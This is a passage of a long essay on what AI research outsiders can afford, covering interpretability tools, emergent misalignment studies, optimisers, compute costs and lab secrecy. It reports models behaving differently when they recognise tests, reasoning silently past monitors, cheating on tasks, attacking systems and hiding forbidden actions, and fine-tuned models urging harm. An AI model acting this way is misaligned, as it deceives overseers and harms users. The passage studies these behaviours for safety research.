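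The reply also depends on distinguishing real discoveries from illusions. Earlier work had found interpretable features in networks that had never been trained. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) raises the same worry about probes, circuits and other methods. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found "significant" brain activity because they had deliberately left out a standard statistical correction.

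Méloux and colleagues, mostly at Grenoble, want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. It should come with a measure of uncertainty and do better than a specific alternative, such as an explanation found by the same method in a random network. This adds work to a study but doesn't require a bigger model. A group that can run an experiment on a trained network can usually run it on a random one too.

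### The pragmatic turn

In December 2025, Nanda, who had done much to bring outsiders into the field, announced a change of direction. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) said that Google DeepMind's team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team would pick problems that matter for the safety of very capable AI and measure its progress on proxy tasks, which are tests on today's models that stand in for those problems. It would try the simplest method first, even if that was a prompt, and use something more elaborate only if it failed.

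In a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda gave Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an influential example. The model often seemed to recognise safety tests, so its good behaviour in them might have been weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested and found that it sometimes behaved worse, a result that did not require a full account of its mechanisms.

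*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* asks researchers in both industry and academia to join. The change suits outsiders with limited computing resources, since a probe or a difference in means takes minutes on a small model. But outsiders may be less well placed to choose problems, because a problem that matters for very capable models may not show up in a model that a university can inspect, and the company that builds the more capable model sees it first.

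A few days later, Leo Gao of OpenAI answered Nanda in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, arguing that complete explanation was still worth attempting.

### Bigger collections and simpler networks

In the same month, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, which provides autoencoders and transcoders for every layer of all Gemma 3 sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion weights. Some of the transcoders write to several layers, as Anthropic's do, so outsiders could use them for circuit tracing. Google reported storing about 110 petabytes of data for the project, roughly five times as much as for the first Gemma Scope. At 2 bytes per weight, the largest Gemma 3 model takes up 54 gigabytes, so it fits on a single high-end chip.

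A team can therefore consider a method overrated and still make it much easier for others to use. Gemma Scope 2 also made doubts about the method easier to test, because critics no longer had to train their own autoencoders or wonder whether they had trained them badly.

That November, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI had trained small transformers to be simple, rather than trying to untangle an ordinary network. They forced nearly all the weights to be zero, so each neuron could connect to only a few others. For a given task, they then deleted parts of the network until only those needed for good performance remained. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same error.

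One task was to close a quoted string in Python code with the right mark, single or double. The researchers could follow the entire computation. An early layer detects quotation marks and records their type. Later, an attention head finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text, where the model predicts the matching mark.

OpenAI released code and a model, so outsiders can study such circuits. But these sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of equal ability. That rules out building a frontier model this way and limits the size of the sparse models a university could train.

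### Back to neurons

By late 2026, some researchers were asking whether anyone had needed the autoencoders. Nick Cammarata had worked with Olah on the image network in which a neuron that responded to both cats and cars made superposition seem necessary. In October 2026, he argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread this evidence. Ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, raised the share of easily interpreted neurons in the network's last layer from almost none to at least 99 per cent.

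Cammarata, now at Goodfire, calls the essay a working hypothesis. The evidence for it is strongest in that image network, where the experiment changes the design but keeps the size fixed. For language models, no one has yet shown that an explanation in terms of neurons predicts what the model does.

Shone and Dunlap did some of this work on open-weight models as part of the Anthropic Fellows programme (*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, 2026). An active neuron in a feed-forward layer adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream, so a researcher can use that vector as a steering vector without training or labelled examples.

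The chosen neurons steered models about as well as trained methods. They detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually not as well as a classifier trained on labelled examples. Google DeepMind had found something similar for features. Shone and Dunlap also examined models whose developers had tried to make them forget dangerous facts about hacking. Most of the forgetting methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

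If neurons turn out to be good enough for most purposes, outsiders will no longer have to wait for a company to train autoencoders and transcoders, because the neurons are already part of any model they download.

### Turning activations into text

Features and neurons are both inconvenient because a person has to work out what each one means. Other methods train a language model to describe activations in words.

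*LatentQA*, from researchers at Berkeley, defined the task as answering open questions about activations. Its training data paired activations with questions whose answers were known from the text that produced the activations. In December 2025, Adam Karvonen and colleagues from several organisations, including Anthropic, generalised the approach in *Activation Oracles*. They inserted activations from a model into the input of a second copy of that model, as if the activations were words, and asked the copy questions about them.

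The researchers trained the oracles on a wider mix of tasks, including guessing the text that surrounded the activations. In one test, a developer had fine-tuned a model to keep a secret word, and the oracle had to find it in the activations even though the word appeared nowhere in the conversation. The best oracles beat all other methods on three of four such tests. The researchers used open models from Alibaba, Google and Meta, and released their code and trained oracles.

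An oracle can only learn from examples where somebody knows the right answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a way around this at Anthropic. They trained two language models together. The verbaliser turns an activation h into a text z, and the reconstructor tries to recover h from z alone. Both learn to reduce

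L = ‖h − reconstruction(z)‖²

If the text leaves out something important, the reconstruction is less accurate. The method uses the same idea as a sparse autoencoder, except that the intermediate description is a few paragraphs of English instead of a list of features. The verbaliser can't learn by ordinary error correction, because it has to choose whole words, so reinforcement learning rewards it for texts that lead to good reconstructions. For the open models, the researchers used GRPO, an algorithm DeepSeek had published.

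They measured success as the fraction of variance explained. A reconstructor that always output the average activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Both models first trained on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

This procedure does not reward a text for being true. To test whether the two models had invented a private code, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shuffled the texts, paraphrased them and translated them into French. Each change lowered the score only slightly, which is good evidence that the ordinary meaning of the words carries the information.

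The texts also contain many made-up claims. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a famous chronicle that the passage didn't mention. General themes were more reliable than details, and a claim was more likely to be true if it turned up at several neighbouring tokens. Researchers can check claims about the input against the passage itself, but they can't check a claim that the model "suspects" something in the same way.

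The researchers used indirect evidence for suspicions about being tested. They changed scenarios in ways that should make Claude Opus 4.6 more or less likely to think it was in a test, such as making them more realistic. The signs of suspicion in the texts rose and fell as expected, even where Claude's written reasoning hardly ever mentioned a test. In 50 transcripts of real programming work, the method flagged two, both conversations about designing evaluations.

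Along with *Natural language autoencoders*, Anthropic released training code and trained autoencoders for several open models. The paper describes a Neuronpedia page where anyone can try them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that Chalnev, an independent researcher, had meanwhile arrived at nearly the same method, so the idea did not require a large company.

Running the method at scale takes a lot of compute. The verbaliser is a full copy of the model under study, and for the Claude models the reconstructor was about two thirds the size of the model. At those proportions, studying a model with 8 billion weights means training roughly 13 billion weights and generating new text at every step. Someone who downloads a finished version needs only the model and its verbaliser, which together take up about 32 gigabytes and fit on one high-end chip.

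Anthropic has also released the Jacobian lens, which translates activations into words with much less computation. It estimates how a small change in a middle layer would affect the model's output, averages this over many tokens, and uses the average to list the words that an activation makes the model more likely to produce. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a better version that sorts activations into clusters, mostly discards those that give poor readings, and uses an improvement from a post on the forum LessWrong. They published the code, the finished lenses and a demonstration on Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model from Alibaba.

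### What outsiders must take on trust

The most striking results still concern models whose internals outsiders can't inspect. In April 2026, Anthropic published a study of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its researchers had the model write stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions, recorded the activations as the model read them back, and averaged them to get a direction for each emotion. Steering the model towards desperation made it more likely to blackmail someone in a test scenario and to cheat on programming tasks it couldn't solve. Steering it towards calm had the opposite effect. Anthropic did not claim in the study that Claude feels anything.

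A student can afford to generate stories with an open model, compute the averages and steer the model. If steering it toward desperation makes it cheat too, the general claim gains support. But if it doesn't, the student can't tell whether Anthropic was wrong or the two models differ.

In a similar case, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The text translations suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user was not a native English speaker. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then searched the training data and found faulty examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in its original language. They didn't publish the examples, so readers can't check that they exist or that they caused the problem.

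| Anthropic's finding | What outsiders can do on open models | What they can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku gets from Dallas to Austin by way of Texas | Draw the graph and swap the state in Gemma 2 2B | The graph and the swap in Claude |
| Desperation makes Claude Sonnet 4.5 more likely to cheat | Build emotion directions from stories and steer with them | The size of the effect in Claude |
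| Faulty training data made Claude Opus 4.6 switch languages | Trace a habit to its source in a fully open model such as Olmo 3 | The faulty examples and their effect |

Some of the findings also concern early versions that Anthropic never released, which outsiders can't even question through the API.

### Anthropic's new priorities

Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that Anthropic's interpretability team had changed its priorities over the past year. The team had mainly aimed to understand neural networks completely by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. It now concentrates on research likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with some basic science that describes models at other levels of detail.

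Lindsey writes that a complete account has proved difficult, while translating activations into text is going well. Anthropic now uses monitors based on such tools on its deployed models, though they aren't reliable enough to be the main defence. The need for these tools has also grown because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who only read what a model writes may miss more. The team also helps investigate incidents in which Claude has attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

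This work will be harder to follow from outside than the work Douglas recommended in 2024. Induction heads are the same kind of thing in a small public model as in Claude, so anyone could look for one. To judge whether a monitor works, a researcher needs to know how often it misses bad behaviour and how often it raises false alarms on real conversations, which only the company has. Investigating an incident requires private transcripts and often training data.

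The methods may remain easy to get. The improved lens came out in October 2026 with everything needed to use it, and the work on neurons in November used only open-weight models. A university could run a translation tool on a fully open model and compare the tool's output with the published training data, which would be a stricter test than Anthropic can carry out publicly on Claude. The kind of silent reasoning that worries Lindsey would be harder to study, because it is strongest in the most capable models. At 2 bytes each, Kimi K3's weights would take up 5.6 terabytes, enough to fill the memory of 70 chips with 80 gigabytes each.

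Neither Anthropic's nor Google DeepMind's interpretability team still has complete explanation of models as a main aim. Shallow Review estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time researchers work on reverse engineering, including academics such as David Bau at Northeastern and Yonatan Belinkov at the Technion. These researchers can still use Gemma Scope 2, the circuit-tracing library and OpenAI's sparse models, but they may have to train their own transcoders for newer models.

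## Which research proved affordable from outside, 2022 to 2026

In April 2024, a month after Douglas advised academics to take up interpretability, researchers at Brown University asked 50 academic AI researchers what computers they could use. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that a typical respondent could use four GPUs for a few days at a time. Better-equipped respondents could use four for weeks or 8 to 16 for days. About 85 per cent had no budget for renting computers, and 41 per cent worked on clusters that could not run one job across several machines. Most used their GPUs to fine-tune models, run them or train small ones. Only 17 per cent did any pretraining, on models with fewer than a billion weights.

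The team then estimated how long such hardware would take to reproduce Pythia-1B, a public model that EleutherAI had trained on 64 GPUs in three days (192 GPU-days). Four A100 chips would need 41 days with ordinary software settings, or 18 days (72 GPU-days) with the best combination of settings the team found. The team calculated both estimates by timing a few training steps and multiplying, so they leave out time lost to crashes and queues.

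A machine with four A100s cost about $85,000 at the time. A $4,000 desktop with two consumer graphics cards could do the same job in 109 days. The next sizes up were much harder. The Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights would occupy four A100s for 170 days.

Fifty volunteers are a small sample, but larger studies found similar results. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined 5,889 papers on large pretrained models from eight leading conferences. Among the roughly one in six papers that reported how many GPUs they used, the median was four. The 229 first authors who answered the study's survey typically spent about four months on a project.

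In *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026) examined 13,921 papers from three language-technology conferences. Among papers that described their hardware, the median peak speed rose from 91 trillion operations a second in 2020 to 1,248 trillion in 2025, equal to that of four A100 GPUs. Each year from 2020 to 2023, the best-equipped fifth of these papers had 84 to 90 per cent of the reported computing power but received 27 to 32 per cent of the citations.

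Papers from modest labs get read, but paper counts omit the experiments that groups drop for lack of GPUs. In Khandelwal and colleagues' survey, two thirds of respondents rated their satisfaction with their computers at 3 out of 5 or lower.

### From 25 minutes to 40,000 years

The formula used to calculate GPT-3's training computation, 6 FLOP per weight per token, also shows how much research costs vary. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of an H100's peak speed, and rents for $2 an hour.

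| Job | FLOP | Time on one chip | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune 32 billion weights on 3 million tokens | 5.8 × 10¹⁷ | About 25 minutes | Under $1 |
| Pretrain 1 billion weights on 300 billion tokens | 1.8 × 10²¹ | 52 days | $2,500 |
| A frontier run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ | About 40,000 years | $700 million |

The second row, which describes Pythia-1B, can be checked against Khandelwal and colleagues' figure of 34 days on one H100. That figure suggests that 4 × 10¹⁴ is cautious for a small model trained with well-chosen settings. With default settings, however, training took about six times as long as a simple estimate based on the chips' advertised speeds.

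Memory is often the bigger obstacle. At 2 bytes per weight, a model with 32 billion weights takes 64 gigabytes and just fits on an 80-gigabyte chip. Ordinary fine-tuning also has to store a correction and some running averages for every weight, which raises the total to about 16 bytes per weight, or 512 gigabytes. The 25-minute job therefore needs at least seven chips.

The usual way round this is LoRA, a method that Microsoft researchers published in 2021. It leaves each table of weights W as it is and learns a small addition:

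W + BA

B is tall and narrow, and A is short and wide. For example, if W has 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns, it holds about 26 million weights. If B has 32 columns and A has 32 rows, together they hold about 328,000 numbers, or 1.25 per cent as many. Training computes corrections and keeps running averages only for the numbers in A and B.

Failed and repeated runs raise the cost further. Hao and colleagues could compare 140 papers with their first authors' survey answers, and 46 per cent of those authors had used more GPUs than their paper stated. Some had left out whole experiments. Twenty attempts at a $2,500 run cost $50,000, which many groups can't afford, whereas twenty attempts at a fine-tuning run may cost only a few dollars, and a student can learn from the failures on the same day.

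### Emergent misalignment

The most influential result from cheap fine-tuning was found by accident. Jan Betley, Owain Evans and others at the nonprofit Truthful AI had trained models to make risky choices, and found that the models then described themselves as risk-seeking. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes what happened when they trained models on insecure code.

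Researchers fine-tuned several models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, on 6,000 examples. Each paired a request for code with an answer that contained an unmentioned security flaw. The tuned GPT-4o wrote insecure code, as expected. It rated that code 15 out of 100 for security and its own alignment, meaning how well its values matched human ones, 40 out of 100.

The researchers asked the model for a napalm recipe, and it refused. But when they asked harmless questions, such as what to do when bored or what it wished for, it sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, praised the Nazis, or advised a user who was tired of her husband to poison him. They called this behavior emergent misalignment and published their findings in February 2025.

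The model gave such answers 20 per cent of the time on eight selected questions and 5.9 per cent of the time on a larger set of 48. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the researchers picked the eight questions after seeing which ones produced interesting behaviour, but fixed the larger set in advance. The lower rate is therefore the better estimate. It is still striking, because the original GPT-4o almost never answered this way.

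The comparisons with other models are what made the result convincing:

- Models fine-tuned on secure code didn't show the effect, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause it.
- Models fine-tuned on insecure code that the user had asked for as teaching material didn't show it either, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025). The flaws alone were therefore not the cause. It mattered that the assistant was giving bad code to somebody who hadn't asked for it.
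- Models fine-tuned to stop refusing dangerous requests gave malicious answers to innocent questions much less often. The insecure code had done more than remove a habit of refusing.

OpenAI's smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo showed the effect less often, and GPT-4o mini showed it only when the question asked for an answer in code.

A small nonprofit could do all this because OpenAI sells fine-tuning through its API. Companies now sell fine-tuning of large open-weight models in a similar way. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) repeats the comparison of training on secure and insecure code with two OpenAI models and two of Alibaba's Qwen models, the larger of which has 397 billion weights. Alignment scores fell in all four models after training on insecure code.

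### Repeating it on small models

In June 2025, a group at Imperial College London reported that other training data produced the effect better than code did. Models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or advice about extreme sports gave malicious answers up to 40 per cent of the time, and their answers made more sense than those of the code-trained models. The group got the effect in open models small enough for one GPU, in one case with a LoRA addition so small that B had a single column and A a single row.

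This made emergent misalignment a subject that university groups could study. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) at Carnegie Mellon University tested how far bad behaviour spreads. They combined three topics (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, criticising and summarising). For each of the twelve combinations, they wrote 4,100 training questions, each with a good and a bad answer. They then fine-tuned a separate model on the bad answers from each combination and tested every model on all twelve.

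Misalignment spread easily across topics but less easily across tasks. A model trained to tutor badly in one subject was more dangerous as a tutor in any subject than as a critic in the subject it was trained on. Most earlier tests had varied only the topic, so they could have missed this difference.

The models, which included Olmo 3, had between 7 and 14 billion weights. Each run took between 20 and 75 minutes on one GPU. At 75 minutes each, all twelve runs would take 15 hours and cost $30 at $2 an hour, not counting the cost of writing the questions and having another model grade the answers.

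### OpenAI's follow-up

OpenAI could also examine GPT-4o's internals. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, June 2025) reported the company's results.

The OpenAI team generated bad advice in eight more subjects, including law, car maintenance and mathematics, and training on each set produced misalignment. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones. The effect also appeared when the team used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model, o3-mini, for bad answers. The model's written reasoning sometimes described it as playing a character, such as a "bad boy persona".

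To find the cause, Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations and then took four steps:

1. Record how active each feature is on the test questions, before and after fine-tuning on bad advice.
2. Keep the 1,000 features whose activity rose most.
3. Add each of these to the original model's activations and see whether it starts giving malicious answers.
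4. Subtract it from the fine-tuned model's activations and see whether the malicious answers stop.

Of the ten features that stood out, the strongest, which the team named the "toxic persona", could make the original GPT-4o misaligned and largely correct the misaligned versions. This suggests that the model had already learned to imitate nasty characters in pretraining, and that training on bad advice made it more likely to imitate them. Further fine-tuning on 200 harmless examples also removed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code.

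Only OpenAI could do this on GPT-4o, but outsiders soon did something similar on models they could download. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, most of them at the University of Bonn, found such features in four open-weight models. Amplifying one feature made an aligned model give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time. They then searched a million web documents from an open pretraining collection for text that activated the features, and found stories about villains and domination. Other researchers could remove these documents from a new training run to test whether the stories taught the models to misbehave, which the match alone doesn't prove.

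### How robust is the effect?

Outsiders could also afford to check inexpensive experiments, and by 2026 they had found several problems. Schreiber and Goldstein, at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models. They trained each open model twice on insecure code and twice on secure code, and counted only the difference between the two. GPT-4o became misaligned again. Only two open models, with 235 and 671 billion weights, did so both times, and three others did so once.

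The results from small models seem to conflict with this because most of those experiments used bad advice, which has a stronger effect than insecure code. A student who had tried the original method on a model with 8 billion weights would probably have found nothing and given up.

Schreiber and Goldstein also saved copies of the models during training, which lasted about 40 steps. By step 8, one model had learned 93 per cent of the skill of writing insecure code and still behaved well on other subjects. In five of the seven runs that produced misalignment, stopping early would have avoided the misalignment and kept at least 90 per cent of the skill. Anyone who fine-tunes models can use this finding, though people who train on bad data by mistake may not know to check for misalignment.

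*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler trap, a difference in answer length. The researchers trained a Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. About 40 safe examples seemed to correct the model's behavior, and the correction lasted through the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers in the dataset were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the second round of risky advice brought the bad behavior back. This doesn't refute OpenAI's correction with 200 examples, which used other data and another model, but it is a good reason to check answer lengths in any such experiment.

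In November 2026, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues at ETH Zurich published *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, which replaced the usual handful of questions with 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, discrimination and flattery. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets, and for 12 of these they also trained a comparison model on good answers to the same questions. The comparison models hardly changed, which supports the original finding. But two models with the same overall rate of misalignment could behave badly in quite different ways, and the single percentages in earlier papers hid these differences.

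Emergent misalignment is real, but it depends more on the model, the data and the length of training than the first reports suggested. Researchers outside the large companies discovered it and made most of these corrections, and a company with far more computing power then studied the same question.

### Outside inventions in large models

Companies have also adopted methods that outsiders invented on small budgets. Three of the best known are FlashAttention, DPO and Muon.

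Tri Dao and four colleagues, most of them at Stanford, published FlashAttention in 2022. With an input of 8,192 tokens, each attention head computes 8,192 × 8,192 scores. At 2 bytes each, these take up 134 megabytes, or 4.3 gigabytes for a layer with 32 heads. Earlier programs wrote all the scores to the GPU's main memory, read them back to apply softmax, wrote the results and read them again, so the GPU spent much of its time waiting for these transfers.

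FlashAttention computes attention scores in blocks that fit in a small, much faster memory next to the processors. It keeps a running total for softmax, as Ring Attention later did across many chips, so it never has to store the full table of scores. The result is the same as standard attention's apart from rounding. PyTorch, the free software in which most researchers build their models, has included the method since March 2023. Academics benefited as well as companies, and Khandelwal and colleagues used it to speed up their reproduction of Pythia.

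This invention was unusually safe to adopt because it doesn't change what the model computes. A company didn't have to worry that the model would learn less well, and a test on one GPU was good evidence of how the invention would work on a cluster of thousands.

DPO, or direct preference optimisation, came from another Stanford group in May 2023. Companies had been teaching models to give better answers by training a second network to predict which of two answers people would prefer, then using reinforcement learning to raise the predicted score. DPO trains directly on the pairs. If p is the probability that the model gives to an answer and p₀ the probability before this training, the loss for one pair is

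−ln σ(β [ln(p / p₀) for the better answer − ln(p / p₀) for the worse answer])

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) and β controls how far the model may move from where it began. At the start both ratios are 1, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.693. Suppose β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the better answer and halves that of the worse one. The expression inside σ becomes 0.1 × (0.693 + 0.693), or 0.139, and the loss falls to 0.626.

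The Stanford group that invented DPO tested it on models with up to 6 billion weights. In 2024, Meta gave outside researchers evidence at a larger scale by reporting its use of DPO for Llama 3, whose largest version has 405 billion weights. Meta found that DPO needed less computation than PPO, the usual reinforcement-learning method, and worked better for following instructions. It also reported that models began repeating themselves or stopping abruptly, because both answers in a pair contain the same formatting tokens and the loss pushed the probability of these tokens up and down at once. Meta therefore left those tokens out of the loss.

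### Muon

Muon began in late 2024 in an online contest to train a small model, about the size of the smallest GPT-2, as fast as possible. Keller Jordan and others developed it there in public. Most language models until then had used an optimiser called AdamW, which changes each weight w by the rule

w ← w − η m / (√v + ε) − ηλw

The learning rate η sets the step size. The average m shows which way recent corrections have pointed, and v is the average of their squares, so the division gives every weight a step of similar size. ε prevents division by zero. The last term, weight decay, shrinks all weights a little at each step.

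AdamW treats each weight separately, while Muon treats a whole table of weights together. Suppose the averaged correction for a table of four weights is

| | Input 1 | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 1.55 | 1.45 |
| Output 2 | 1.45 | 1.55 |

This correction has a strength of 3 when the two inputs rise together, but only 0.1 when one rises and the other falls. If the corrections stay steady, AdamW turns all four numbers in it into about 1, which loses the second pattern. Muon turns them into 1, 0, 0 and 1, which gives both patterns a strength of 1. It approximates this result with five rounds of matrix multiplication, which GPUs do quickly.

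A contest on a tiny model was poor evidence that Muon would work on a very large one. Moonshot supplied better evidence in early 2025. According to *MuonAll* (2025), Moonshot added weight decay, adjusted the step size and trained a model with 16 billion weights on 5.7 trillion tokens. It released that model with intermediate checkpoints, then used Muon with the QK-Clip correction described earlier to train Kimi K2, which has a trillion weights. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) reports that the leading open mixture-of-experts models released since 2025 with published recipes have also used Muon.

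### Gains that shrank

From 2023, a series of papers announced new optimisers that trained models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, but the companies mostly ignored them. Wen, Hall and colleagues at Stanford investigated why in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025).

"Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them" compared AdamW with ten alternatives on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion weights, tuning the settings of each method separately. Many earlier papers had copied AdamW's settings from GPT-3. Changing only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast on a small model, so a new method could appear to double the speed of training without being any better. Against a well-tuned AdamW, the best alternatives were 1.4 times as fast at the smallest size and 1.1 times as fast at the largest. At 1.2 billion weights, they no longer did better than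 AdamW on ordinary tests of language and reasoning.

Hardware also affected the results. Another group, which seems to have worked mainly with one to eight H100s, had found that two other methods beat Muon. Wen and colleagues, who had the equivalent of about 12 H100s, found the opposite. They suspect that the difference came mostly from batch size, the number of tokens processed before each change to the weights. A lab with few chips tends to use small batches, which make each change noisier and favour methods that average out the noise. It could therefore choose the wrong method for a large cluster even if it made no mistakes.

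Wen and colleagues also fitted curves to their results, which predict that a model with 7 billion weights, trained on about 20 tokens per weight, would do slightly worse with Muon than with AdamW. Moonshot's success with K2 doesn't settle whether this prediction is right, because K2 had a different design and far more text, and Moonshot didn't train a second K2 with AdamW, which would have cost about $4 million by the formula above. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) reports that Muon needs 10 to 15 per cent fewer tokens than AdamW. This is close to the Stanford figure for 1.2 billion weights and would still save a company a lot of money.

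Gains can also grow with model size, as a more recent case shows. *Tune the Baseline First* (Xin, 2026) tested an earlier proposal to vary Muon's weight decay during training, using very small models with 1.9 to 15 million weights in use per token. The new version used a third less computation than the old one when both had the same settings, but only about 3 per cent less after Xin tuned each separately. Because that small advantage grew with model size, a lab that dismissed the method after one small test might have been wrong.

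These cases partly support Douglas's view that academics without a signal from the big labs can't tell which problems matter. Outsiders spent years on optimisers that turned out to help little. But much of the trouble came from careless comparisons, and a university group diagnosed this and published its findings with its code and training logs. The misleading results with random rewards on Qwen models had a similar history. Good practice can't fully replace evidence at scale, since nobody at Stanford could check the prediction for a model with 7 billion weights as thoroughly as the results for 1.2 billion, let alone test a model with a trillion.

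The gap between the models outsiders use and the models companies build makes this worse. In *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier*, Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked at which pretrained models scientists in all fields use. In 2024, nearly three quarters of the models scientists used had fewer than a billion weights, while about three quarters of the new models developers built were larger than that. Many of the small models were image models that did their job well, so size matters more to people who study AI than to people who use it as a tool.

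### What each kind of research costs

In September 2026, the computer scientist Dimitris Papailiopoulos argued that important work does not need 10,000 GPUs. John Thickstun replied that the cost of entry has still risen. There is good evidence for both claims. Emergent misalignment, DPO and FlashAttention all came from groups with far fewer than 10,000 GPUs. But researchers using four GPUs in 2025 were usually using data-centre chips, and the median hardware in Chen and colleagues' papers had become nearly 14 times as fast in five years.

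Some departments are also better able to keep up than others. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that research spending at the best-funded tenth of US computing departments in one survey rose from at least $28.5 million to at least $45.5 million in the latest year, but barely changed at the poorest quarter. These figures cover all of computing, including theory, which needs hardly any equipment.

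The costs below are rough, assume $2 per GPU-hour and leave out salaries.

| Direction | Typical cost | Access needed | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Free to $50 per experiment with finished tools; far more to train a full set of autoencoders | Open weights | The explanation may not hold for a frontier model |
| Fine-tuning experiments | $1 to $50 per run | Open weights, or an API that offers fine-tuning | The effect may depend on one model family or a quirk of the data |
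| Evaluation | API fees, from a few dollars to many thousands for long agent tasks | API | Models improve or learn the answers, and the test stops being informative |
| Theory | Mostly time | Published methods | The assumptions may not fit real models |
| Optimisers | About $2,000 for one long run at 1.2 billion weights, and dozens of runs for a fair comparison | Public text and code | The gain may vanish with better tuning or larger models |
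| Data studies | About $1,000 per trial on a model with 8 billion weights | Open weights, and open training data to trace causes | The best mixture may change with size |
| Pretraining | $2,500 for 1 billion weights; hundreds of millions of dollars at the frontier | Public text and many GPUs for weeks | One failed run can use up the budget, and the model may be too weak to be interesting |

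## How much the companies publish, as measured in 2025 and 2026

Bricken was giving an impression when he said that working methods were probably not being published. The Financial Times gave it some support in April 2025 by reporting that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its own researchers to publish. Other groups have since counted companies' papers and scored what companies disclose about their models, but their results depend heavily on what they chose to count.

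### Google DeepMind's publication rules

The newspaper cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists, who described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) reports that researchers now needed several approvals before publishing and that some papers had to wait six months. This six-month embargo applied to papers on generative AI that the lab considered strategically sensitive. The lab blocked other papers entirely, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*.

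The scientists thought the lab wanted to keep useful techniques from rivals and protect Google's image. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that the lab held back research that showed Google's own models performing worse, as well as research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* quotes one current researcher as saying, "I cannot imagine us putting out the Transformer paper for general use now".

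DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to wider research. But Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian start-up Iris.ai, told The Next Web that it was hard to imagine the lab releasing something as important as AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein shapes, so readily under the new rules.

A six-month delay does less harm than a refusal to publish, but the field can change a lot in six months. When OpenAI released an early version of o1 in September 2024, outsiders were guessing how such models learn. By March 2025, they were correcting mistakes in DeepSeek's published training rule.

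The Financial Times relied on anonymous sources, but Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, later said much the same in public. He told Albergotti (2026) in a January interview, *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, that some work "can't be shared quite as openly anymore" because of commercial pressure. He called this a shame but understandable.

People at other leading labs had told Albergotti that secrecy hardly slows progress, because researchers change employers so often that their work might as well be published. That may be true among the companies. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) gives figures from the data firm Zeki Data on where researchers and engineers who left DeepMind over the previous year went: 25 per cent to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI. Those three companies can use what their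 recruits know about training Gemini, but university departments don't get that knowledge.

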